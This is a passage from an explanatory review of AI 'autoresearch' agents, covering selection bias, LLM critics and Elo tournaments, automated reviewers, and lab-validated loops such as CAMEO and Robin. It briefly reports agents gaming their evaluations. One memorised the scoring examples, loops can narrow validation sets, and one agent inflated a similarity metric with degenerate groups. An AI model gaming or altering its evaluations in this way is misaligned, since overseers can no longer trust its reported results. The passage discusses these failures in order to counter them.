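The Nokia Bell Labs study *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) gives a reason they often behave this way. The researchers had agents build a system that finds documents relevant to telecom fault reports. Without explicit guidance, the agents kept adjusting standard settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers added variables for other design choices, the agents mostly switched between the options provided instead of writing new code.

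The agents' best system put a correct document first for 34.3 percent of queries, compared with 20.0 percent for a standard model trained by people and 38.0 percent for the company's best system. The company's system combined several models, generated extra training data and re-ranked the results. The agent that built the 34.3 percent system tried none of these techniques, even though its instructions described them. The agents took ten weeks, compared with ten months for the human work, so agents may still be useful to a team that is short of time.

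### Amazon's twelve weeks

Amazon used autoresearch on a much larger problem. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of a book recommendation system. In the larger part, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours. That part's model learned to represent each book as a point, with related books close together. The test measured how often the six books nearest to one a customer had bought included the customer's next purchase.

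An engineer's four weeks of work had produced a score of 3.79 percent. An agent that could change only settings and network design reached 3.73 percent, much as the critics would expect. A single agent that could rewrite the training program reached 4.17 percent and then stalled. Adding an agent that repaired code before each run raised the score to 5.48 percent, and adding another that suggested a new direction whenever progress stopped raised it to 6.90 percent.

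One suggestion was to stop refining the model and improve its inputs with information about which books customers bought together. Over the next three experiments, the score rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent. Changing the information the model received goes well beyond tuning. In another experiment, the agent noticed that about 83 percent of books had no purchase data and therefore no position. Without being asked, it wrote a method that placed them using their text.

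Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that the increase to 6.90 percent doesn't show how much each added agent contributed, because later set-ups came after more experiments and built on earlier discoveries. That score also comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18 percent, which is 1.63 times the hand-tuned score instead of the headline 1.82 times. The gain is still large, but it was measured on past purchases, and tests with customers were still under way.

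### A change that tuning could not have made

The clearest counterexample is The Agentic Scientist's campaign on converting documents into adapters, which are changes to a model's weights. The method splits a long document into pieces, creates an adapter for each piece and merges the adapters. In the artificial test with hidden numbers, the model often output the wrong number because the merge mixed up the facts.

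Accuracy stayed at or below 51.7 percent until the system used the question to guide the merging, by comparing it with each piece of the document. This raised accuracy to 90.8 percent without adding any trainable parameters. The system then reached 98.0 percent by removing irrelevant text around the best-matching passage and splitting the document at natural boundaries so that no fact was cut in half.

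This result goes beyond hyperparameter tuning, because changing a learning rate or layer count could not have introduced the question into the merging step. Its scientific importance is less certain, since the system took a familiar idea from document search, matching a question to passages, and applied it in a new place. Trimming the text around the relevant passage also seems to require building the adapter after the question arrives, which loses some of the benefit of absorbing a document once and reusing the adapter.

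Much of the work these systems do lies between the two extremes. In the mathematics campaign, The Agentic Scientist combined several published training techniques and tuned their settings. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) likewise reports improvements on three training tasks from changes that went beyond adjusting numbers. All of these searches seek a higher score. Whether that amounts to tuning depends on what the agent can change and whether it uses that freedom.

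### The best of fifty useless changes

Any search that picks the best of many results will partly pick luck. Suppose an agent tries 50 changes, none of which has any real effect. The scores still differ because of random noise, which for simplicity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the share of it below a given point, the best of n scores exceeds the average by

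σ ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)<sup>n−1</sup> dx

in expectation. The term inside the integral covers the case where one of the n scores lands at x and all the others fall below it. For n = 50 the result is about 2.25σ. It is 1.54σ for ten changes and 2.51σ for a hundred, so the illusion grows slowly but does not go away.

A single useless change, chosen in advance, has only about a 2 percent chance of producing a result at least two standard deviations better than average. Among 50 useless changes, the chance that at least one looks this good is about 68 percent.

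Suppose σ is 0.001 and the true loss of every program is 0.9800. The best of 50 will then show a loss of about 0.97775 by luck alone, so the loop will have kept changes that don't help. If the agent next finds a change that really lowers the loss by 0.001, its measured loss will average 0.9790 and beat the record only about 11 percent of the time, so the loop will usually reject it.

A keep-if-better loop would also accept more than one useless change along the way. The starting program has the first score, so the first change has a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the next a one-in-three chance, and so on. Over 50 changes, the expected number of records is

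1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/51 ≈ 3.5.

The same calculation for 700 changes gives about six. Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain all 20 of Karpathy's improvements if they came from one unbroken run, though restarting the search would allow more lucky improvements. The faster training of the larger model is better evidence, because it tested the changes in a new setting. But it tested them as a group, so some of the 20 may have contributed nothing.

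In a Hacker News discussion that simonpure started, a reader noticed that the last accepted change in Karpathy's published autoresearch plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. Fixing the seed for the whole search would rule out this particular change, but not lucky results in general. Even a trivial edit can alter the course of training, so two programs run with the same seed can still score differently by chance, and fixing the seed only makes those differences repeatable.

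### What repeated seeds and fresh data correct

A score can be lucky because of how training happened to go or because of which examples the test happened to contain. A simple way to write this is

observed score = true quality + luck in training + luck in the test data.

Repeating a run with different seeds reduces only the luck in training. Averaging r runs divides the standard deviation of that luck by √r, so with four runs per change, the best of 50 useless changes would look about 1.12σ better than average instead of 2.25σ. This takes four times as much computing. Trying each change once and repeating only the most promising ones with new seeds takes less. The new average must exclude the original runs, because picking the best results favors lucky runs.

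Results can vary a lot with the random seed. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, the three CMA-ES searches ended with losses from 0.9741 to 0.9829. The best nearly matched the winning hybrid's average, while the worst did worse than the code-editing agent. In The Agentic Scientist's mathematics campaign, the best program from the two-worker runs sometimes failed to train properly when the researchers ran it again, because the search had chosen very aggressive settings.

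The AI Scientist runs extra seeds through replication nodes, but its prompt for finding weaknesses during the search tells the model not to criticise a lack of statistical rigour, because the system will deal with that later. Later repeats can show that the chosen program scored well by luck, but they can't recover a better program that the search passed over because of one unlucky run.

Training with more seeds can't show whether a program scores well only because it happens to suit the validation examples, since every repeat uses the same examples. Checking this requires data that the search has not used to choose between programs. If the researchers also retrain the selected program with new seeds, its score on that data isn't inflated by selection for lucky seeds or for a chance fit to the validation examples.

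Fresh data also expose agents that deliberately exploit the score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two agents the same task with recordings of Quran recitation. One agent favoured general solutions even when they scored worse, while the other memorised the examples used for scoring. Once the instructions disclosed that a separate set of examples existed, the second agent stopped memorising and the large difference in their scores disappeared. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) adds that loops with a single score may also improve it by narrowing the validation set, which is a reason to prevent the agent from changing the evaluator.

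Fresh data can't correct a poor metric. In Amazon's second system, which sorted books into nested groups, the agent found that creating more groups raised the within-group similarity score. Many of the deepest groups then held only one book, which made them useless for browsing. Testing on new books would have given the same high score, so the team had to add a limit and another measure.

Fresh data also become less useful with repeated checks. If a team checks the final score, returns to the search and checks again, the final test starts to influence which program the team selects. After 50 such checks, the team is again choosing the best of 50 scores and needs another untouched set of data.

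## Critics, tournaments and automated reviewers

Research ideas and draft manuscripts can't be ranked by a measured loss, as candidate training programs can, so many systems have a language model judge them. This judge, or critic, may be the same model that wrote the text, given different instructions.

A critic can improve a text because finding a fault is often easier than avoiding one. The critic also starts without the reasoning that led the writer to the fault, and the scaffold can give it a literature search or the experiment's logs. Suppose an agent proposes that a lower learning rate will help the digit-recognition network. A critic might object that the plan runs each setting only once and never tries longer training at the old rate. The scaffold adds this objection to the writer's context, and the writer includes repeated runs and longer training in the next draft. A score alone,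 such as 6 out of 10, would only help to choose between drafts.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of its research system with one loop. A critic reads a candidate and accepts it, rejects it or returns it with feedback for another attempt, up to a set number of rounds. The system drops an idea that still falls short after the last round.

Self-criticism alone may not add much. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports 30 expert ratings of plans from several workflows. The workflow that relied on a model criticising and revising its own plan came last, with 2.33 out of 5. Ding and colleagues mention a similar problem in chemistry, where the developers of the agent ChemCrow found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator.

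### Co-Scientist's agents

Google's Co-Scientist, which its developers described in *Nature* in May 2026, makes hypotheses compete with each other. A scientist sets a research goal, and a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models proposes, criticises and ranks possible answers. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) lists seven agents:

- The supervisor breaks the goal into steps and runs the other agents in parallel.
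- The generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, some of them after a simulated debate.
- The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps the system cover more than one direction.
- The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer and checks hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty.
- The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs, sometimes with a simulated debate between them.
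- The evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the results enter the tournament as new competitors.
- The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the debates, passes them to the other agents and writes the final research proposal.

In an invented example, the goal is to find an existing drug that might slow liver scarring, and one hypothesis proposes a drug that blocks a certain enzyme. The reflection agent finds a paper showing that healthy tissue needs the same enzyme to heal. The hypothesis loses its next debate on this point, and the evolution agent writes a version with a shorter treatment. The meta-review agent notices that several other hypotheses lost for similar reasons, so the generation agent's instructions now include a warning about healing. The system doesn't retrain the underlying model, so the agents improve during the run only because the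 text they read improves.

According to Google DeepMind, Co-Scientist uses most of its computation to verify hypotheses against the literature and scientific databases. These checks can catch a hypothesis that contradicts known results but can't establish one that goes beyond them, so its developers also worked with outside scientists on laboratory tests.

Co-Scientist had the highest feasibility score, 3.00 out of 5, in the small expert comparison that placed self-criticism last. It tied for the highest novelty score, 4.17, with a workflow that used Gemini 3 Pro without Co-Scientist's tournament. The comparison had only thirty ratings across all the workflows, too few to show how much the extra agents contribute.

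### What an Elo rating measures

Co-Scientist's tournament uses Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If two hypotheses have ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, the expected score of A is

E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

After the comparison, A's new rating is

R<sub>A</sub> + K(S<sub>A</sub> − E<sub>A</sub>),

where S<sub>A</sub> is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single result can move a rating.

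Suppose K is 32 and a hypothesis rated 1200 beats one rated 1400. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only about 8 points.

An Elo tournament only requires a model to judge which of two hypotheses is better. *EvoScientist* (2026), which describes another system that ranks ideas this way, explains that pairwise comparisons can give a stable ranking even when individual judgements are noisy. The model also doesn't need to score hypotheses consistently, so that a 7 out of 10 always means the same thing.

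A rating measures how often a hypothesis wins before a particular judge against the rivals it has met. The winner gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up, so the average rating of a fixed pool stays the same however good or bad the hypotheses are. A rating of 1600 therefore doesn't show how likely a hypothesis is to be true, and it can't be compared with a 1600 from another tournament.

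More comparisons reduce the effect of luck but not the judge's biases. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good hypotheses 64 percent of the time. With enough comparisons, the longer one's rating will settle about 100 points higher, the gap that corresponds to a 64 percent success rate in the rating formula.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested how well a model can judge such pairs. They rewrote papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR as project proposals and paired accepted papers with rejected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time. In a five-round tournament, its ten highest-ranked papers had an average human review score of 6.42, compared with 4.69 for the bottom ten. But a judge that works on one kind of text may be close to useless on another. When the researchers used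 the same judge to separate strong from weak ideas in their own study, it agreed with the expert reviewers only 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The experts were themselves an unreliable standard, since they agreed with each other only 56.1 percent of the time.

### The Automated Reviewer

The AI Scientist applies the same approach to finished manuscripts. Its Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini with the review guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. The model reviews the PDF five times independently, each time listing strengths and weaknesses and giving scores. In a sixth call, a model acts as the area chair (a senior reviewer), weighs the five reviews and makes the final decision.

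Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's actual decisions. The training data for o4-mini might include older decisions, so the fairest test uses papers from 2025. The figures for human reviewers come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged about a tenth of the submissions.

| | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
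| Rejected papers it accepts | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers it rejects | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The human committee and the Automated Reviewer have the same balanced accuracy here because their errors are equal but opposite. The human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

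The kind of error matters a great deal when most manuscripts are poor, as may well be the case for a system that produces them in bulk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 manuscripts deserve acceptance, and the error rates stay the same:

| | Good papers accepted | Poor papers accepted | Share of acceptances that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 83 of 100 | 468 of 900 | 15% |
| Human committee | 48 of 100 | 153 of 900 | 24% |

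Only about 15 percent of the papers that the Automated Reviewer accepts would deserve acceptance. The figure was about 56 percent in the 2025 test, where 44 percent of the papers were acceptances. Its rejections are more useful. It would reject 449 of the 1,000 manuscripts, only 17 of them good, so it could serve as a first filter for a person who reads the rest.

These calculations assume that the conference's decisions are correct and that the reviewer makes the same errors on generated manuscripts as on papers written by people. The second assumption may be too generous, because language models write fluently whether or not the experiment worked, and the Automated Reviewer has no access to the code or logs.

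Lu and colleagues also use the reviewer to compare models, and find that newer models produce papers with higher scores. A reviewer that is too lenient can still rank models correctly if it is equally lenient to all of them. But the higher scores could come from better research, more persuasive writing, or both.

### ScientistTwo's simulated peer review

In ScientistTwo, which researchers at Google Cloud introduced in September 2026, a review can lead to new experiments. The system starts from the problem in a published paper and tries to beat the paper's method. Once it has a method and a draft, a reviewing system called ScholarPeer lists the draft's weaknesses and rates the draft from 1 to 10. If the rating is below 8, one agent plans experiments to address the weaknesses, another runs them, and a third revises the draft. ScholarPeer then reviews the draft again.

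A separate agent, the meta-reviewer, decides whether the result meets the standard of a leading conference. If not, the system changes the method itself and keeps the change only if the new results are better. In one project, the task was to make a language model forget selected information. The published method scored 0.705 on the main measure, and ScientistTwo's first method scored 0.897. The meta-reviewer judged this insufficient, and the revised method scored 0.916.

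Nam and colleagues tested ScientistTwo on 107 problems from papers at three leading conferences. It beat the published results on 86, at an average cost of about $3,800 per problem. The average improvement was 25.2 percent, though the median of 7.7 percent gives a better idea of a typical case. They then scored the papers with ScholarPeer and with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had played no part in the system's development. The following results are for the problems from ICML, whose source papers had all earned "spotlight" status, a distinction above ordinary acceptance:

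| Papers | ScholarPeer: rating, share accepted | Stanford reviewer: rating, share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, before review | 5.2, 46.9% | 5.6, 49.0% |
| ScientistTwo, after one round | 6.9, 79.6% | 5.8, 73.5% |
| ScientistTwo, after two rounds | 7.6, 93.9% | 5.7, 69.4% |
| Human spotlight papers | 6.9, 79.7% | 6.1, 96.9% |

The first round seems to have improved the papers, since the outside reviewer also accepted more of them. That reviewer's average rating rose by only 0.2, so many drafts were probably just below its acceptance threshold. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new experiments from that of the rewriting, because Nam and colleagues report no version that only revised the text.

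In the second round, however, ScholarPeer accepted seven more of the 49 papers, while the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. The drop of two may be chance, but there is no sign that the second round improved anything except ScholarPeer's acceptance rate. ScholarPeer also rated the generated papers above the human spotlight papers, while the Stanford reviewer rated them below.

Nam and colleagues emphasise that ScientistTwo's papers scored higher on average than the accepted papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. This is true under both reviewers, but it leaves out the ICML papers, which make up most of the test. Across all three conferences, the Stanford reviewer accepted 94 of the 107 human papers (88 percent) and 62 of ScientistTwo's 86 (72 percent). ScientistTwo produced no paper for the other 21 problems, so it had an accepted paper for 58 percent of the 107 problems.

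Nine experienced human reviewers also assessed 33 of the generated papers. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equal to the human paper, they gave them an average of 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of baselines and benchmarks, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. These ratings are stronger evidence than either automated score that the manuscripts are competitive. However, ScientistTwo began each project with a recent, successful paper that had already identified a good problem and a way to measure progress on it.

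### Ideas before and after the experiments

Judges of an idea have less evidence than judges of a manuscript, because an idea has no results yet. Two Stanford University studies show how much this matters. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so their scores are now dated.

In the first study, Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing. Each proposed one new way of prompting models, on one of seven topics. An agent produced ideas on the same topics, and a model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style to hide their origin. Then 79 experts, some of whom had also written ideas, scored the proposals blind from 1 to 10. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly. The researchers may not have offered their best work,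 since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot.

In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the first study to carry out. The agent had generated 24 of these ideas and people had written the other 19. The participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

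| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Their final averages were also lower, but with only 43 projects this difference was not significant. The study therefore supports the claim that experts overrated the model's ideas in advance, but doesn't establish that those ideas were worse than people's.

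In later work, software also runs the experiments. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas into code and tests hundreds of them in parallel. Newer models proposed ideas, saw which had worked and proposed more. On one task, training a small model for mathematical reasoning, the best result rose from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On another, the search cut the time needed to train a language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Feedback from experiments helped the models find ideas that work. How they compared with the best people depended on the task, and results on both tasks were easy to score.

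*HindSight* (2026) evaluates research ideas against later papers instead of running experiments. A system receives only the literature from before a certain date, and its ideas count as successful if they match papers published after that date. Ideas that a model judged more novel were less likely to match (a correlation of −0.29). This is evidence against using such ratings to predict where a field will go. It is weaker evidence about whether the ratings measure originality, since an idea that nobody else has will match no papers.

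Automated checks can misjudge whether an idea is new. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), annotators compared 45 generated ideas with related papers and judged 28 to be novel and 17 already done. The check from the first version of The AI Scientist rejected 11 of the 28 novel ideas and 11 of the 17 old ones. Some other checks rejected almost every idea, and some rejected none. The sample included 20 ideas chosen because automated checks had objected to them, and only one annotator judged each idea, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, describes a checker that did better, agreeing with expert labels on 81 percent of 32 ideas. Another specialised checker had a correlation of 0.384 with expert ratings, almost the same as the 0.385 of GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model.

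### Loss of diversity

Ideas that look good individually may vary little as a group. Suppose ten agents are asked to improve digit recognition, and all ten propose distorting the training images in some unusual way. A judge who sees only one proposal may reasonably call it novel, but someone who sees all ten will notice that they amount to one idea and that no agent has reconsidered the network or the training objective.

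The Stanford group found a strong effect of this kind in 2024. Their agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, with instructions not to repeat earlier titles. Software counted an idea as a duplicate if its text was too similar to that of an earlier one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, so generating another thousand would have added little.

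*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares generated ideas with human papers that cite the same starting literature. The average distance from that literature was 0.322 for the generated ideas and 0.410 for the human papers. The generated ideas were closer in all twelve scientific fields, even though the agents could search far beyond the papers they started with. Part of the gap may come from comparing first proposals with published papers, which have usually changed during months of work. A paper can also cite an earlier one for a minor reason.

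Training a model on experimental results can make the problem worse. In their 2026 study, Si and colleagues also used results as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The average idea improved but the best did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Research depends more on the rare outstanding idea than on the average one.

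Systems can work against this by making variety a goal. Co-Scientist's proximity agent groups similar hypotheses within a run, but it can't prevent thousands of scientists from receiving similar suggestions in separate runs. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a method that looks for coherent research directions that people are unlikely to think of. Its evaluation includes blind human ratings and an automated attempt to carry out each idea, which is sensible because nonsense would also increase variety.

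### Optimising for the judge

A system that uses a judge's score to improve its output will also learn, or find by chance, whatever else raises the score. Suppose the score is the sum of an idea's quality and its appeal to this particular judge, and that the two vary independently and by equal amounts. The best-scoring of 50 ideas will then be about 1.6 standard deviations above average in quality, which is less than the 2.25 expected if the score measured only quality, but still much better than a random choice.

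Repeated revision is riskier than a single choice because the writer sees the objections and can answer them with words instead of evidence. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and compared them with untested rewrites. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and giving it access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have worked, but the judge had no evidence that they would.

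Developers can use a different model as the critic, which helps if the models have different weaknesses. In the example with 50 ideas, averaging two judges whose tastes are unrelated raises the quality of the winner from 1.6 to about 1.8 standard deviations. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so their tastes are probably somewhat related, which would make the gain smaller.

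Another safeguard is to keep one judge out of the loop and use it only for the final evaluation, as Nam and colleagues did with the Stanford reviewer. Without that reviewer, the second round of revisions would have looked like a clear success. Like a held-out dataset, a held-out judge is most useful when developers consult it rarely, because repeated use can lead them to tune the system to it. It can also miss the same flaws as the first judge, particularly if both read only the manuscript.

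Human panels provide a more independent view, but they are slow and expensive, and experts can be wrong. In the Stanford studies, human experts overrated the model's ideas, and their scores before the experiments were mostly poor predictors of the scores afterwards. Their judgement is more useful once there are results to examine, especially if they can inspect the code as well as the paper.

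## Feedback from laboratories, data and formal checkers

A well-worded proposal may win over a judge, but its wording can't affect an X-ray measurement. Such a measurement is more useful to a research agent during the research, when it can lead the agent to drop a wrong hypothesis and try another, than at the end, when it can only confirm or reject the finished product.

### Mechanical and validated loops

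Ding and colleagues use this difference to classify closed loops. They call a loop validated only if an outside test, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, determines whether a result changes the next hypothesis. They call it mechanical if the system's own score determines this.

Suppose an agent is looking for a better catalyst and has a formula that predicts how active a compound will be. In a mechanical loop, the agent proposes a compound, calculates its predicted activity and keeps the compound if the prediction goes up. In a validated loop, a chemist or a robot makes the compound and measures its activity. If a compound predicted to be highly active turns out to be inert, the agent has to revise its idea of what makes a catalyst active.

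Ding and colleagues found closed loops in nine of the 24 working systems they examined. Seven of the loops were mechanical. For an eighth, the developers claimed a closed loop but released nothing showing how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020, had a validated loop. The researchers added CAMEO by hand for comparison, and it predates language-model agents, so no language-model agent in their sample had a validated loop.

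The result is weak evidence about laboratory science, because 19 of the 24 systems do machine learning research, where feedback naturally takes the form of a score. Physical loops do exist elsewhere. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, describes Rainbow, a group of four robotic modules that carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals while optimising their efficiency and colour purity. The labels are also uncertain, since a second coder, working only from abstracts, agreed with the first on the level of autonomy for only five of ten systems.

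### How CAMEO chose its measurements

In *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning*, Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020) used CAMEO to find a material for optical memory. Optical memory of this kind stores data by switching a material between crystalline and amorphous (disordered) states, which have different optical properties. The team prepared a wafer with 177 spots, each containing different proportions of germanium, antimony and tellurium. They wanted to find the spot whose bandgap (roughly the lowest energy of light that a material absorbs) differed most between the two states.

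CAMEO's hypotheses were maps showing which crystal structure forms at which composition. In each cycle, it ranked the possible maps by how well they fit the data so far, chose the next spot and measured its structure with an X-ray beam. Meanwhile, a human expert calculated the spot's bandgap difference from optical measurements the team had taken beforehand. Both results went into the next cycle, 20 to 25 minutes later.

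At first, CAMEO chose spots that would improve the map. Once the map had largely settled, CAMEO used it to search for the best material. Extreme properties tend to occur within particular structural regions or along their boundaries, so the map helped it decide where to look. On the 19th cycle, after about ten hours, it found a material with a bandgap difference of 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 electronvolts for a standard memory material. Measuring all 177 spots would have taken more than 90 hours. The team reproduced the material's properties on several wafers and built a device that survived at least 30,000 switching cycles.

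Building the map helped the search. In repeated simulations using the recorded data, CAMEO was at some points an average of about 20 measurements ahead of a standard method that searched for the best bandgap difference without a map.

CAMEO's loop meets the rule because an X-ray result could show that a map was wrong, and the revised map determined what CAMEO measured next. People made the wafer, set the goal and processed the optical data, but the rule concerns where the feedback comes from, not how much of the work people do.

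### ChatBattery's final test

ChatBattery also ended with a laboratory success, but the feedback in its loop came from calculations. In *Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it to improve NMC811, a common material for the positive electrode of lithium-ion batteries. The language model GPT-3.5 proposed changes to the chemical formula. Software looked up each proposal in two databases of known materials and calculated its theoretical capacity, the most charge it could store per gram. If that capacity was lower than NMC811's, the system retrieved a similar compound with a higher capacity and added it to the next prompt.

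This produced 100 candidates. The system removed duplicates, leaving 89, and then used rough estimates of electrical charge and ease of preparation to cut these to 20. A language model compared the 20 in pairs to judge which would have the higher voltage, and the top three went on to more detailed calculations and to the laboratory. These three stored 174, 169 and 160 milliampere-hours per gram, compared with about 135 for NMC811.

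The theoretical capacity depends only on the number of lithium atoms n in the formula and the molar mass M in grams per mole. The standard equation, in milliampere-hours per gram, is

capacity = 26,801 × n / M.

The equation gives about 276 for NMC811, which has one lithium atom and a molar mass of 97.3. The best of the three candidates replaces some of the metal with silicon and magnesium, which are lighter. This lowers the molar mass to 91.0 and raises the result to about 295, an increase of 7 percent. The measured increase was 28.8 percent, so most of the gain came from something the score used to guide the loop did not include. The equation also gives a higher score to any lighter substitute, even one that would ruin the battery.

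Ding and colleagues therefore treat the synthesis as a final check. It is good evidence that the three materials store more charge than NMC811 under the test conditions, but weaker evidence for ChatBattery's method of choosing them. Without measurements of rejected candidates, nobody can tell whether the filters picked better materials than random selection would have.

*Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that after Co-Scientist generated proposals for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, people validated some of them in the laboratory. This is stronger support than a high rating in the system's own tournament. For a loop to count as validated, however, the laboratory results would also have to shape the next hypotheses.

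### Robin's two rounds

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, did use laboratory results in this way. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe how they applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A revised account appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Robin coordinates three agents: Crow and Falcon search the literature, and Finch analyses data. The work was divided as follows in the 2025 version:

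| Step | Robin | People |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | | Named the disease |
| Choice of test | Reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms and ranked ways to test them | Changed one material in the chosen test |
| First candidates | Reviewed about 400 papers, then proposed and ranked 30 drugs | Took the top five |
| First experiment | | Grew the cells, ran the test, uploaded the data and specified the analysis |
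| Analysis | Estimated each drug's effect and proposed a follow-up experiment | Repeated the analysis as a check |
| Follow-up | Looked for changes in gene activity | Ran the experiment and prepared the raw sequencing data |
| Second round | Proposed new drugs and analysed the results | Tested ten of them and repeated the analysis |

The chosen test used cells from the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer behind the retina that engulfs and digests worn-out parts of light-sensing cells. This process, called phagocytosis, works poorly in patients with the disease, and Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it. Robin suggested feeding the cells fluorescently labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads that light up once engulfed, because these were available. An instrument then measured the glow of thousands of individual cells.

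In the first round, a compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells, and Finch found that one gene, which encodes a pump that removes fats from the cell, had become three times as active. Robin then used the first-round results to propose more drugs. The best of the ten the team tested was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

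By Ding and colleagues' rule, this looks like a validated loop that has run once in full, though Robin was not among the systems they coded. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". This slightly overstates the AI's role, because people changed the test material, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on experts' prompts for reliable analyses.

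In the 2025 version, Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives later figures of 1.89-fold for the system and 1.75-fold for people. The analysis is difficult partly because an analyst has to decide which signals come from single living cells and which from debris, clumps or dead cells. Robin can run ten separate analyses and combine them, which reduces random variation but would not correct a mistake that Finch makes every time.

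It is also unclear whether the second round found a better drug. The later figure for Y-27632 is nearly twofold, about the same as for ripasudil. In the 2025 experiments, the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues note that a definitive comparison would need different doses and longer exposure.

Ripasudil made retinal cells from a laboratory cell line take up more beads over a few hours, and the team later confirmed the effect in cells grown from human retinal stem cells. These experiments do not show that the drug clears the debris that builds up in a patient's eye, or that clearing it would preserve sight. The treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia. Robin's loop could reject a drug that failed to increase phagocytosis, but it could not test whether increasing phagocytosis helps patients.

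The idea was also closer to earlier work than the result may suggest. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in cells from human donors, and other researchers had proposed ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues say Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. They present this as a connection between existing findings, which is useful for a literature agent to find.

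### Proof checkers and executable tests

Mathematics can provide feedback that is much faster and clearer than biology's, and almost impossible to game. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, people or agents write a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks.

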